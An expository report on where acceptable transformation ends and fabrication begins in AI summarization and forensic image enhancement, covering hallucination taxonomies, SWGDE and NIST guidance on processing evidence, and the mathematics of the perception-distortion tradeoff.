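# Where permissible transformation ends and fabrication begins in AI editing and summarization

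## What faithfulness means when content is changed

In research on automatic summarization and editing, faithfulness is the agreement between a system's output and its source. It matters when people rely on a substitute for the original, as when a clinician reads a summary instead of the full chart or a juror watches an enhanced copy of a surveillance video. Large language models now do much of this work. For example, *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists three products that summarize patient records for clinicians. These systems have to change their source material, so a constraint on them must specify which changes are allowed.

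Take a short news item as the source:

> The city council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. In March, engineers found cracks in two of the bridge's six supports. The bridge will reopen in October if the state approves the funding.

A system might return any of these:

- A cut: "The city council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs."
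- A paraphrase: "On Tuesday councillors decided, by seven votes to two, to shut the Mill Street bridge for repair work."
- An inference: "Nine council members voted on closing the Mill Street bridge."
- An invention: "The council voted to close the Mill Street bridge, which carries 12,000 cars a day."

Most editors would accept the cut, the paraphrase and the inference, but delete the traffic figure, which appears nowhere in the item. An instruction to change nothing would rule out all four equally, because each differs from the source. It would allow only a full copy, which is not a summary.

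A softer version lets the system delete words but not add any. The cut passes, but the paraphrase and the inference fail along with the traffic figure. This version also allows some bad cuts. "The bridge will reopen in October" uses only the source's words, but it turns a conditional plan into a promise.

For *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) collected 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made from 100 news articles by extracting only sentences or parts of sentences. Annotators found at least one problem in 30.3% of them. One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, that they leave their trash behind, and that "that's why" an Indian army team planned a clean-up. A system dropped the sentences about trash, so the summary implied that the army was going because climbers fail. The 30.3% should be discounted somewhat, because the systems are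 old and most of the problems were missing context, such as a pronoun with no clear referent (15.4% of summaries). But 3.9% of summaries had a pronoun that pointed to the wrong thing and 1.1% had a false connection between sentences, which is enough to show that word-for-word copying doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

### Source, output and world

In this report, the source is the text, image or recording that a system receives. A transformation is any operation, such as summarizing, editing or enhancing, whose output will stand for the source. A claim is a single statement in the output that a reader can check on its own. An output is faithful if it agrees with the source, whether or not the source is true, and accurate if it agrees with the world. Fabrication is content that the output presents as coming from the source but that the source does not support.

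"Support" usually means entailment. A source entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source is true. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) builds a labelling scheme on this relation, and the scheme fits the bridge example well. Here, D stands for the source document, E for outside knowledge about the world, and s for a sentence of the summary.

- If D entails s, and every event or relation in s has an equivalent in D, then s is explicitly supported. The cut and the paraphrase belong here.
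- If D entails s without stating it, s is implicitly supported, like the nine voters.
- If D entails the negation of s, then s contradicts the source.
- If D entails neither s nor its negation, and D and E together do not entail s either, s is fabricated.
- If D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do, s is "out-dependent".

The out-dependent class is the gray zone of the title. In one example, a summary credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six Masters titles, while the article mentions only green jackets. Only a reader who knows that the Masters champion receives a green jacket will find the sentence supported. Annotators classified 2,044 summary sentences from several models, the most recent of them GPT-5, as 61% explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported, 12% fabricated and 9% out-dependent. Even the example of the nine voters depends slightly on E, since the reader has to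 know that each council member casts a single vote. A constraint that permits inferences therefore also has to specify how much outside knowledge an inference may use.

A summary can be faithful to its source without being accurate, and vice versa. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user who asks where the Games took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is accurate but unfaithful to the source, while the faithful answer, "Mars", is false. Likewise, if the reporter miscounted and the council really voted 6 to 3, the cut is a faithful summary of an error. If the bridge does carry 12,000 cars a day, the traffic figure is accurate but still a fabrication, because readers will believe that the news item contained it, which they would not if the figure appeared in a clearly marked editor's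 note.

Researchers call such made-up content hallucination, but they disagree about what the term covers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that applying the term requires first settling what counts as the truth, how much of it is available to the model, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In the paper's summarization example, the reference is the source document, which overrides all outside knowledge. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is judged false, while a claim that can't be settled from the reference is labeled "unknown". The claim about 12,000 cars would be unknown unless one also assumes, as the example does, that the article is a complete account of events. Anyone writing a faithfulness constraint has to decide whether to allow unknown claims, because allowing them would permit most inventions.

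Confusing faithfulness with correctness also spoils measurements. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people label 900 question-and-answer pairs for factual correctness, then had language models judge the same answers under different instructions. A judge of faithfulness flags an answer if it contains any claim that the reference answers do not entail. A judge of correctness flags it only if a claim contradicts the reference answers or is specific and false. A true addition therefore fails only the faithfulness test. On 300 answers from one model, GPT-5.4 with a faithfulness-style prompt wrongly flagged 110 and missed 1. With a correctness prompt, it wrongly flagged 20 and missed 13. These were general-knowledge questions with short reference answers, where a true extra detail does no harm. For a summarizer, the danger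 is presumably that a judge told to look for "factual errors" would accept true additions, though Valjakka and colleagues did not test this.

### Adding, altering and omitting

An output can depart from its source by addition, substitution or omission. *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text* (Huidrom and Belz, 2023) compared 15 error schemes from machine translation, summarization and related tasks, and found almost complete agreement on these three categories. It distinguishes them by what would fix the output: removing something for an addition, replacing something for a substitution, and putting something back for an omission. So the traffic figure is an addition, a vote on "Monday" would be a substitution, and the reopening without its condition is an omission.

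That missing condition shows how an omission inside a sentence can leave a claim that the source does not entail. The loss of a whole sentence is harder to spot. A summary that skips the cracked supports may be correct in every claim, yet its reader will not know why the council acted. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that missing information leaves no stretch of output to inspect. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) describes the difference in terms of precision, the share of the output's content that also appears in the source, and recall, the share of the source's content that survives. A reviewer can check precision by going through the output claim by claim, but has to start from the source to check recall.

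Judging faithfulness also requires a view of what should be kept, because a summary that keeps everything is a copy. Lin and colleagues define an omission as salient content that the summary does not cover, where salience is the probability that a clinician would have included it. Some tasks also call for additions. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) describes simplification as removing unimportant information and adding important details, such as definitions, and notes that importance depends on the goal.

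Omission is often the most common failure in recent evaluations. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. They also cite a study of GPT-4 summaries from emergency departments that found omissions in 47% of summaries and hallucinations in 42%, so the gap varies considerably with the model and the task. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro made 68 omissions but no hallucinations or distortions when answering questions about research papers. It also gave 51 pieces of information that the experts' answers lacked, all of which the papers supported. An evaluator who treated the experts' answers as the source would have wrongly counted those 51 pieces as unsupported additions.

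Reviewers catch some of the three failures more reliably than others. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a test in which language models reviewed draft answer keys with planted errors and caught 71–86% of the wrong entries but only 10–15% of the deletions. Answer keys are not summaries, and the gap may shrink when reviewers have more to work with, but a second model that only reads over the draft seems to be weak protection against omission.

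None of these categories measures harm. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) objects that hallucination taxonomies classify the text and leave out its effect on the reader. The concept of material change accounts for that effect. A change is material if it could alter what a reader or viewer concludes for the purpose at hand. Dropping the funding condition is material to someone planning bus routes for October but hardly matters to someone studying how the council votes.

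### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Much of the literature sorts errors by another pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, which goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020). They called a hallucination intrinsic if the system misused material from the document, and extrinsic if it added material that the document did not contain. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document did not count as hallucinations. One of the news articles they used was about the candidates for mayor of London. A summary that called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" contained an intrinsic hallucination, because it recombined the article's words into a claim the article did not confirm. Another summary gave the year of the election, 2016, which was an extrinsic hallucination even though it was true.

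Later papers define the terms differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. This is now the usual meaning, and it changes how some cases are classified. For example, the claim about Khan is extrinsic if the article does not say whether he had been mayor. Bang and colleagues instead define extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data, and intrinsic hallucination as anything the input does not support, which makes the 12,000 cars intrinsic. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" can therefore be compared across papers only if the papers define it the same way. None of these definitions covers omission.

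Maynez and colleagues also asked whether true additions should count against a system. They reported no consensus in the field, but favoured accepting additions that improve the summary and are factual given the document and background knowledge. The question mattered little in practice at the time. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries they tested contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. In the newer data of Ding and colleagues, sentences that outside knowledge supports (9%) are nearly as common as fabricated ones (12%). The studies differ in their articles and units, so the comparison is rough, but a constraint that doesn't cover true additions now leaves many cases undecided.

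### Rules and standards, outputs and processes

People who write such constraints sometimes ask whether they should be "bright-line" or "process-based". That is not a real choice, because the two words answer different questions. "Bright-line" describes the form of a constraint. A bright-line rule applies without judgment, whereas a standard needs judgment in each case. "Process-based" describes its object. A process-based test looks at how someone made the output (the steps, the tool, the operator, the record), whereas an output-based test compares the output with the source. Form and object combine freely:

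| | Object: the output | Object: the process |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | No number may appear in the summary that is not in the source. | The system must keep the original file and log every edit. |
| Standard | The summary may not materially change the meaning of the source. | The operator must use methods suited to the material. |

Instructions to language models mostly set standards for the output. Ding and colleagues prompted the model to stick to the text of the passage when summarizing it. A grading prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) allows paraphrase but accepts a sentence only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails each of its factual claims. The prompt makes this standard stricter by adding "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful", but the grader still has to judge what is trivial.

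The number rule needs no such judgment, but the bridge item shows its limits. The rule rejects the 12,000 cars. It also rejects the nine voters, a correct inference, unless the checker reads only digits, in which case "twelve thousand" would pass too. It allows the vote on "Monday" and the promise that the bridge will reopen in October. A rule is easier to apply than a standard, which requires judgment every time, but it covers less because it misses whatever its author did not foresee.

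Forensic image examiners rely heavily on process constraints, but these have a different weakness. An edit log can accurately record that the system deleted "if the state approves the funding", and the summary will still mislead. The log does show a reviewer exactly where to look, which the summary alone does not.

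## What forensic guidelines allow in image enhancement

Forensic image examiners routinely lighten dark security camera frames, sharpen license plates and straighten fish-eye views, and a jury may later see the altered evidence. Much of the American guidance comes from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a body of specialists that writes its documents by consensus. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025) defines enhancement as "any deliberate alteration" intended to improve the appearance of an image or of features within it.

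The conditions for such alterations are in SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines*, a 2016 document that SWGDE still listed as current in August 2026. Any change to an image is acceptable on four conditions:

1. The examiner preserves the original and works on a copy.
2. The examiner documents the steps well enough for a comparably trained person to understand them and extract comparable information from the image.
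3. Whoever presents the result presents it as a processed image.
4. The examiner follows the other recommendations in the guidelines.

The first three conditions cover the process and the label, and can be met without checking the image itself. An examiner who painted a gun into a suspect's hand, kept the original, logged each brush stroke and labelled the exhibit "processed" would satisfy all three. Only the fourth condition rules this out, with a warning against artifacts that add misleading information and against loss of detail that could lead to an erroneous interpretation. This warning applies to the output and comes close to a ban on material change. In a parallel guide from the standards organization ASTM (2019), changes to an image "shall" meet the conditions on documentation and labelling, and a separate clause repeats the warning about misleading artifacts.

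### Keeping a record

An examiner can show that a working copy matches the original by means of a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. If the two files give the same hash, their contents are the same for all practical purposes. SWGDE recommends this check in its *Best Practices for Digital Forensic Video Analysis*, whose March 2024 edition also asks analysts to record the order and settings of each process so that others can reproduce the result. (A new edition followed in December 2025.)

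The order of even simple edits can change the resulting image. Digital images usually store brightness as a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If an examiner adds 60 to two neighbouring pixels with values of 210 and 240, both reach the maximum of 255. Subtracting 60 then leaves both at 195, and the difference between them is lost. If the examiner subtracts first, the pixels go to 150 and 180 and then return to 210 and 240. If a log listed both steps but not their order, no one could tell from it which image the court was looking at.

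The amount of detail in the record depends on what the image is for. On this point, SWGDE refers examiners to an older group, the Scientific Working Group on Imaging Technology (SWGIT), which ceased operations in 2015. According to the Office of Justice Programs' abstract of *Best Practices for Documenting Image Enhancement*, SWGIT considered a standard operating procedure enough documentation for Category One images, which show what a photographer saw or a camera recorded. For Category Two images, which experts will analyze, it said examiners should document the techniques in every case.

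Some laboratories document the processing in the exhibit itself. Under the *Video Results Procedure* (2024) of one state crime laboratory, analysts put a title screen before each video sequence to state what processing they performed. They arrange the sequences from the final result back to the original recording. A viewer who watches to the end can therefore tell the enhanced version from what the camera recorded.

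### Mild and severe operations

SWGDE attaches a warning to most of the operations it describes. It does not rank the warnings, but they run roughly from mild to severe as follows.

| Operation | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Lightens or darkens the image | Detail disappears in the light or dark areas |
| Contrast | Widens the gap between light and dark | Detail disappears in both |
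| Nonlinear contrast | Adjusts a chosen range, such as the shadows | Lost detail, reversed colors, artifacts, a false impression of the lighting |
| Sharpening | Raises the contrast of small detail | Noise and existing artifacts stand out more; the scene may no longer look as it did |
| Random noise reduction | Lowers the contrast of small detail | Relevant detail disappears |
| Pattern removal | Takes out a repeating pattern, such as a window screen | Relevant detail disappears with it |
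| Deblurring | Counteracts a known cause of blur | Noise or a wrong model of the blur limits the result |
| Warping | Changes where things are relative to each other | Objects lose their natural appearance |

Most of these warnings are about the dose. SWGDE considers a lightly sharpened image an accurate representation of the scene. A heavily sharpened one may not be, although it can still help an examiner to interpret small details. A row of six pixels shows why. The row crosses the edge between a dark area and a lighter one:

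60, 60, 60, 120, 120, 120

A simple sharpening filter compares each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, then pushes it further from that average. In the row 60, 60, 60, 120, 120, 120, the third pixel is 20 below its local average of 80, and the fourth is 20 above its local average of 100. If the filter adds the difference once, the row becomes 60, 60, 40, 140, 120, 120, and the edge is easier to see. If it adds the difference three times, the row becomes 60, 60, 0, 180, 120, 120, with a black line along the edge that a viewer could take for a seam or an outline. The formula is the same in both cases, and SWGDE gives no number that separates "low" from "high", so an examiner has to judge the difference from the image and the question at hand.

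Noise reduction has the opposite risk. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood will remove a single dark speck, whether the speck is sensor noise or a small mole on someone's cheek. This can change what an examiner concludes, even though the filter adds no new object to the picture.

The *Image Processing Guidelines* give no warning about cropping, the simplest form of omission. SWGDE's video guide partly fills this gap by asking analysts to consider whether anything outside the area of interest, such as a clock, a street sign or a bystander, bears on the analysis. A crop that removes such details can mislead in the same way as a summary that leaves out the cracked supports of the Mill Street bridge.

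### Enhancement and restoration

SWGDE distinguishes enhancement from restoration. Enhancement is any process intended to make an image look better. Restoration is an attempt to undo a specific degradation, such as motion blur or lens distortion.

A sharpening filter and a deblurring filter may produce similar pictures, but they need different justifications. An examiner can sharpen any image without knowing why it is blurry. To remove motion blur, the examiner has to describe the blur mathematically, for instance as a movement of a certain number of pixels in a certain direction, then design a filter for that movement. According to SWGDE, the result is limited by the noise in the image, the accuracy of the description, and the impossibility of replacing information that is totally lost. SWGDE therefore includes whether anyone has accurately modeled the degradation among the questions that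 examiners may face in court about restoration software.

The same distinction applies to changes in an image's geometry. Warping stretches an image like a rubber sheet, and an examiner can use it to flatten the image of a poster wrapped around a pole. Geometric restoration uses a transformation designed for the particular lens or mirror that distorted the image.

Sometimes an examiner can check a restoration against something known. If the photographer placed a card with known shades of gray in the scene, the examiner can adjust the image until the card matches those shades. SWGDE notes that people commonly assume the other objects will then have the right values too. The assumption is reasonable when the same light falls on everything, but less so for a face in shadow beside a card in the sun.

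Restoration therefore involves a claim about how the scene looked, which can be false. Similarly, when an AI edits a transcript, shortening a clumsy sentence is like enhancement, while replacing a garbled word with the one the speaker "must have" used is like restoration and needs evidence about what garbled the word.

### Resizing adds pixels

Analysts often have to enlarge a small face or license plate before they can examine it. Enlarging a digital image requires adding pixels, so a rule against adding anything would prohibit it. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* nevertheless accepts three standard methods, which calculate the new pixels' values differently.

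Here is a small part of an image, with a dark area on the left and a light area on the right:

```
40   40   40   200   200   200
40   40   40   200   200   200
40   40   40   200   200   200
40   40   40   200   200   200
```

Suppose a program enlarges an image with 4 rows of 6 pixels by inserting one new pixel between each pair of neighbours, across and down. The image now has 7 rows of 11 pixels. It has grown from 24 pixels to 77, so 53 are new, whatever method the program uses to fill them in.

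Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the value of the nearest recorded pixel. Bilinear resizing averages the four surrounding recorded pixels, giving closer ones more weight. Bicubic resizing uses sixteen. In a common version of the bicubic formula, a new pixel halfway between two recorded pixels in a row gets 9/16 of each of their values, minus 1/16 of the value of the next pixel on each side.

The rows in this grid are identical, so the neighbours above and below make no difference and one row is enough to show the result. The new values, in bold, are calculated as if the dark and light areas continue beyond the grid.

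| Method | The row after enlargement |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 40 **40** 40 **40** 40 **40** 200 **200** 200 **200** 200 |
| Bilinear | 40 **40** 40 **40** 40 **120** 200 **200** 200 **200** 200 |
| Bicubic | 40 **40** 40 **30** 40 **120** 200 **210** 200 **200** 200 |

Nearest neighbour resizing only copies existing shades, but the result can be blocky and make a curved object look square. Bilinear resizing puts a gray of 120 on the edge, where the camera recorded no gray. Bicubic resizing does the same and also leaves a faint fringe on each side. On the dark side, the fringe has a value of 30 (9/16 × 40 + 9/16 × 40 − 1/16 × 40 − 1/16 × 200), which is darker than anything in the original grid. SWGDE warns of blurred edges and halos with both bilinear and bicubic resizing. In this example only the bicubic values overshoot, because a bilinear average always stays within the range of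 the pixels being averaged.

SWGDE accepts all three methods because the program calculates the new values from nearby recorded pixels, so they are not random, and because the formulas are well known, so another examiner with different software can repeat the calculation and get a similar result. For example, anyone who applies the bicubic formula to the grid above will get 30. SWGDE adds that enlargement may help a viewer see subtle details but adds none that were absent from the recording, and it calls the opposite belief a common misconception.

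The right resizing method depends on how the image will be used. For measurements, SWGDE generally prefers nearest neighbour, which leaves the recorded edges where they were. It also prefers this method for objects only a few pixels across, such as a weapon in someone's hand, because smoothing could mislead viewers about how much detail the camera captured. For a larger object such as a car tire, bicubic resizing may show the shape more realistically. An image enlarged with bicubic resizing could therefore be suitable for recognizing a vehicle but not for measuring it.

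Enlarging an image tenfold in each direction turns one recorded pixel into a hundred. SWGDE tells practitioners to be aware of how much a single pixel can affect the result when the enlargement factor exceeds 4. Televisions, phones and courtroom monitors also resize images to fit their screens, usually without notice. SWGDE therefore recommends preparing exhibits beforehand at a known magnification and having the original ready for comparison.

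### Tools trained on other images

The resizing document has one short section on machine learning. SWGDE tells practitioners to be cautious with these methods because it can be hard to identify what the methods did to an image and to replicate the steps. The wording dates from 2022, and SWGDE listed the document again in December 2025 under the same version number, 1.1.

This caution is weaker than it appears, because it concerns only the record. A developer could address it by fixing the model version and any random numbers the model uses, and logging both. Every examiner would then get the same output, but that output could still show a scar the person does not have.

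SWGDE's other reason for accepting the standard formulas separates the two kinds of tool better, but it is too imprecise, because a trained model also calculates new pixels from recorded ones. The model's output depends on its training images as well, whereas a bicubic value depends only on the recorded pixels and a set of weights that nobody fitted to other pictures. So the test has to be whether the new values derive only from the recording and a general formula.

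The source of the added pixels' values matters more than the number of pixels added. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* reports expert testimony in *Washington v. Puloka* that an AI tool had multiplied the pixels in a video about 16-fold. Bicubic resizing to four times the width and height also multiplies the pixels by 16, so 15 of every 16 are new. A court can ask where the new values came from only if it knows that someone used such a tool, and Resch, in *Digital Parallel Construction*, warns of AI processing steps that prosecutors never disclose to the defense.

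In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing*, a reference document that addresses false detail in photographs used for facial recognition. In facial recognition, an investigator submits a photograph and the system returns a list of candidates with similar faces. An investigator with a poor photograph may be tempted to run it through a generative tool first. The document's main example is GFP-GAN, a model that restores damaged or low-resolution photographs of faces.

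In one test, a facial recognition search using a security-camera image returned the correct person's mugshot with a low score. After enhancement, the correct person no longer appeared on the list. The tool had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and color around the eyes and mouth. The document also warns that enhancement can produce high scores for the wrong people, and that a tool's training data can affect the face's apparent age or racial features. Some faults are grotesque and easy to spot, but others are subtle enough to be convincing. These examples don't establish error rates, and the document acknowledges that there is no known research on how widely investigators use such tools with facial recognition.

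The document calls for "extreme caution" with generated faces but does not ban them, so an investigator may use one to search for candidates. Any decision that a candidate is a possible match must be based on a comparison with the original image, not the generated one.

This rule stops an examiner from confirming a match based on a feature that the software generated, such as a nose. It doesn't help if the search missed the correct person because of the enhancement, since the examiner will only compare photographs that the search returned. Searching with the original as well would presumably reduce that risk. If the original is very blurred, it may also lack the detail needed to rule out people whom the search returned because they resemble the generated face.

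A similar rule would work for summaries. A lawyer could use AI summaries to find the relevant contracts among thousands, but would have to read the contracts themselves before advising a client. The rule would have the same gap, because the lawyer would never see a contract whose summary left out the key clause.

SWGDE has gone further with sound than with pictures. Its *Best Practices for Enhancement of Digital Audio* (August 2025) lists "deep learning filters (trained neural networks)" among its proposed remedies for wind noise, fabric rustle, background noise and overlapping voices. These filters appear beside older techniques with no special warning, and the same general safeguards apply to both. Examiners should test software with unpublished algorithms before using it, record the version and settings, and compare the result with the unprocessed original.

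Examiners should also listen to what the filter removed, in case it took out part of the speech. This checks directly for omissions, and a reviewer of a finished summary has no equivalent check. It is less suited to catching additions. If a neural network turned a mumble into a clear but wrong word, the examiner would have to notice the error by comparing the output with the original, and might hear the wrong word in the original too because the clear version had suggested it.

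The same document proposes no repair for gaps in a recording, where samples are missing. The examiner is to note where the gap is and how long it lasts. None of the other guidelines rules out filling in missing material as explicitly.

SWGDE's other guidance says less about AI. The processing section of the March 2024 video guide names no AI method. *Artificial Intelligence Trends in Video Analysis*, a 2021 SWGDE overview, deals mainly with tools that recognize faces, objects and license plates, and takes no position for or against AI. It does ask for validation on reference data with known answers, including some statistics on false positives and false negatives, and for records of software versions. The resizing caution doesn't ask for validation, which can reveal that a tool with repeatable results is consistently wrong.

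The imaging group of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) drafted a best practice manual on video enhancement with European Commission funding (Amped Software, *S-FIVE project releases a ton of useful resources*, 2015). The draft predates GFP-GAN and similar tools, so it offers little help in deciding how to treat them.

### When the camera has already processed the picture

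All these rules refer to an original, and critics can object that a modern phone does not record one. Before it saves a file, the phone may merge several exposures, suppress noise and sharpen edges. If the "original" is already a computed picture, strict limits on what an examiner does next seem arbitrary.

The SWGDE image guidelines acknowledge that creating an image inside a digital camera "involves a significant degree of image processing". They list high dynamic range (HDR), a common phone technique, as a form of enhancement. HDR combines several exposures of one scene to show detail in both the bright and the dark parts, and SWGDE warns that too wide a range can show more than the eye would normally see. An examiner who merges exposures in the laboratory must keep the separate files and document the steps, but when a phone merges them, the merged picture may be the first file that anyone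 can preserve.

SWGDE defines the original as the first instance of the image recorded on any media, or an accurate and complete replica of it. An earlier edition of the ASTM guide, ASTM (2012), gives as examples of a "primary image" a picture recorded on a flash card and one downloaded from the internet. A downloaded picture may have been edited any number of times, so "original" describes an image's place in a chain of files and does not imply that the image is unprocessed.

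This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, because a comparison needs a fixed starting point and the first available file provides one. An examiner can account for each change made after that point, whatever happened earlier. But the definition does not guarantee that this file is accurate. If a phone's software adds plausible texture to a distant face before saving the picture, the false texture becomes part of the original. The examiner can then meet all four of SWGDE's conditions and produce an enhancement that is faithful to the file but still misrepresents the face.

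Other parts of the guidance help a little. The audio document lists processing by the recording system as a possible source of distortion. The video guide calls for analysts to identify the recording device's make and model, which could at least alert them to what its software does. SWGDE also warns that a file's format does not reveal a picture's history, since a picture saved in a format that preserves every pixel may have started as a heavily compressed JPEG. SWGDE leaves the question of whether a picture is genuine or manipulated to a separate examination, called image authentication.

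The same applies to a summarizer that works from an automatic transcript. If the speech recognizer transcribed the witness's "fifty" as "fifteen", someone has to go back to the recording to find the error.

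## Why detail missing from a source can only be guessed

When no better recording exists to go back to, software that adds detail has to get it from somewhere else. A little algebra shows how much a recording leaves open. Write

y = Ax

where x is the scene as a list of pixel values, A is the operation that blurred or shrank it, and y is the recording. Each recorded value is a weighted sum of scene values, ignoring noise for now. The null space of A is the set of changes n for which An = 0. Such a change alters the scene but leaves the recording the same, because A(x + n) = Ax + An = y.

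Suppose a camera records only the average brightness of two pixels, and that average is 100. The scene may have been an even gray, (100, 100), or an edge facing either way, (60, 140) or (140, 60). Brightening one pixel and darkening the other by the same amount leaves the average unchanged, and these changes, written (t, −t), make up the null space. With whole-number brightness values from 0 to 255, the recording fits 201 different pairs.

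If a camera records a block of 4 by 4 pixels as one value, that value gives only the average of the 16 pixels. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, about 10^35 different blocks average exactly 100. Any tool that increases the number of pixels 16-fold, like the one in *Washington v. Puloka*, has to produce one of them. The resizing formulas that SWGDE accepts determine which one by a fixed rule.

One way to check a sharpened picture is to shrink it again and compare the result with the recording. The pair (80, 140) fails this check because its average is 110, not the recorded 100. The pairs (60, 140) and (140, 60) both pass, although they cannot both be right. Matching the recording is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Even if the scene was (60, 140), the recording does not support the claim that the right side was brighter.

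PULSE, a face upsampler that Menon, Damian and colleagues at Duke University presented in 2020, relied on this check. It searched the outputs of a face generator for one that matched the small input picture when shrunk. It could turn 16 by 16 pixels into 1,024 by 1,024, so the input left 4,095 of every 4,096 dimensions undetermined. That June, Twitter users gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man. That face roughly matches the pixelated photograph when shrunk, so the check could not reveal that it was the wrong person.

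### The price of a realistic picture

Suppose that (60, 140) and (140, 60) are the only possible scenes and are equally likely. If a program answers with the blurred pair (100, 100), it is always off by 40 at each pixel, for a squared error of 1,600 per pixel. If it picks one of the sharp pairs at random, it is exactly right half the time and off by 80 at each pixel the other half, for a squared error of either 0 or 6,400 per pixel and an average of 3,200. The blurred answer has half the average squared error even though it is never right.

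Blau and Michaeli (2017) prove in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that this conflict is general. They define distortion as the average difference between an output and the true image, using any measure of difference. Perceptual quality depends on how closely the outputs as a group resemble real images as a group. It can be measured by how often an ideal observer, shown equal numbers of real images and outputs, correctly tells them apart. A success rate of 50% means that the observer is only guessing and the outputs are perfectly realistic.

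In the two-pixel example, the best available combinations lie on a straight line:

| Strategy | Squared error per pixel | Observer's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always blur | 1,600 | 100% |
| Blur half the time, guess half the time | 2,400 | 75% |
| Always guess | 3,200 | 50% |

Blau and Michaeli's main theorem covers degradations that nobody can reverse with certainty, and it assumes that the measure of distance between the two groups of images is convex, a technical condition that the common measures meet. Under these assumptions, the best attainable realism never gets worse as the permitted distortion rises, and the last improvements in realism require the largest increases in distortion. The theorem holds for any measure of distortion, so choosing a better one will not remove the tradeoff. It allows special cases in which realism and low distortion don't conflict, but the paper shows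 that when the least-distorted answer is unique, an arbitrarily small change to the problem can bring the conflict back.

The factor of two comes from a separate theorem, which applies only to squared error. A program that picks at random among the scenes that fit the recording, in proportion to their probability, has exactly twice the minimum squared error. Perfect realism therefore never requires more than twice the minimum, and in some problems it requires less. When Blau and Michaeli compared 16 upsamplers on fourfold enlargement, the most realistic ones had nearly √2 times the lowest root-mean-square error, or almost twice the lowest squared error.

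Guessing the most likely scene every time has a different drawback. Suppose (60, 140) has a probability of 70%. The answer with the least error is then (84, 116), with an error of 1,344 per pixel, while a random draw in proportion to the odds has an error of 2,688. Always answering (60, 140) gives a sharp result with a fairly low error of 1,920, but it gets every instance of the less common scene wrong. Something similar may have happened with Obama's photograph, if the generator produced white faces more readily than Black ones.

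Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, connect realism with hallucination through uncertainty, meaning how widely the errors spread for a given recording. They measure it by entropy power, which for a bell curve in one dimension is the variance. Suppose the scene is (100 − t, 100 + t), where t follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 40. The inherent uncertainty, which no program can get below, is 40² = 1,600. If a program draws its own t from the same curve, its error is the difference between two independent draws, which has twice the variance, 3,200.

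Their theorem says that the uncertainty of any method is at least η(P) times the inherent uncertainty, where

η(P) = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1)

Here d is the number of dimensions and P is the permitted departure from realism. Cohen and colleagues measure P by a Rényi divergence, a distance between the true scenes and the outputs for the same recording. At P = 0 the factor is 2, so perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty. At P = 1 the factor falls to 1.04 in one dimension but only to 1.91 in a thousand. For a whole image, then, permitting a small departure from realism reduces the uncertainty very little.

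The theorem does not assume a particular distribution of scenes, but it is informative only if the possibilities spread over a continuous range in every dimension counted. With only two possible pairs, the inherent uncertainty in this sense is zero, so doubling it also gives zero. The squared-error result covers that case.

Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of hallucination. *Hallucination Score* (2025) objects that it does not distinguish between wrong details that people would judge very differently. A wrong arrangement of leaves and a wrong scar might add equally to the uncertainty, but only the scar is likely to matter to an investigator.

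### When detail can be recovered

Detail sometimes survives blurring. Suppose a lens mixes two neighbouring pixels, so that the camera records 60% of the first plus 40% of the second, and then 40% of the first plus 60% of the second. The camera records values of 60 and 140 as 92 and 108. The recorded difference is 16, a fifth of the true difference, so an examiner who knows the blur can multiply it by 5 and recover the original values without using information from other pictures.

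If the lens mixes the pixels 51 to 49, the exact values are 99.2 and 100.8, which the camera rounds to 99 and 101. The examiner has to multiply the difference by 50, which gives (50, 150), so rounding alone has caused an error of 10 at each pixel. At 50 to 50, both values are 100 and the edge is gone. For this reason, *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) uses a "generalized" null space, which includes detail that the recording contains too faintly for anyone to recover reliably.

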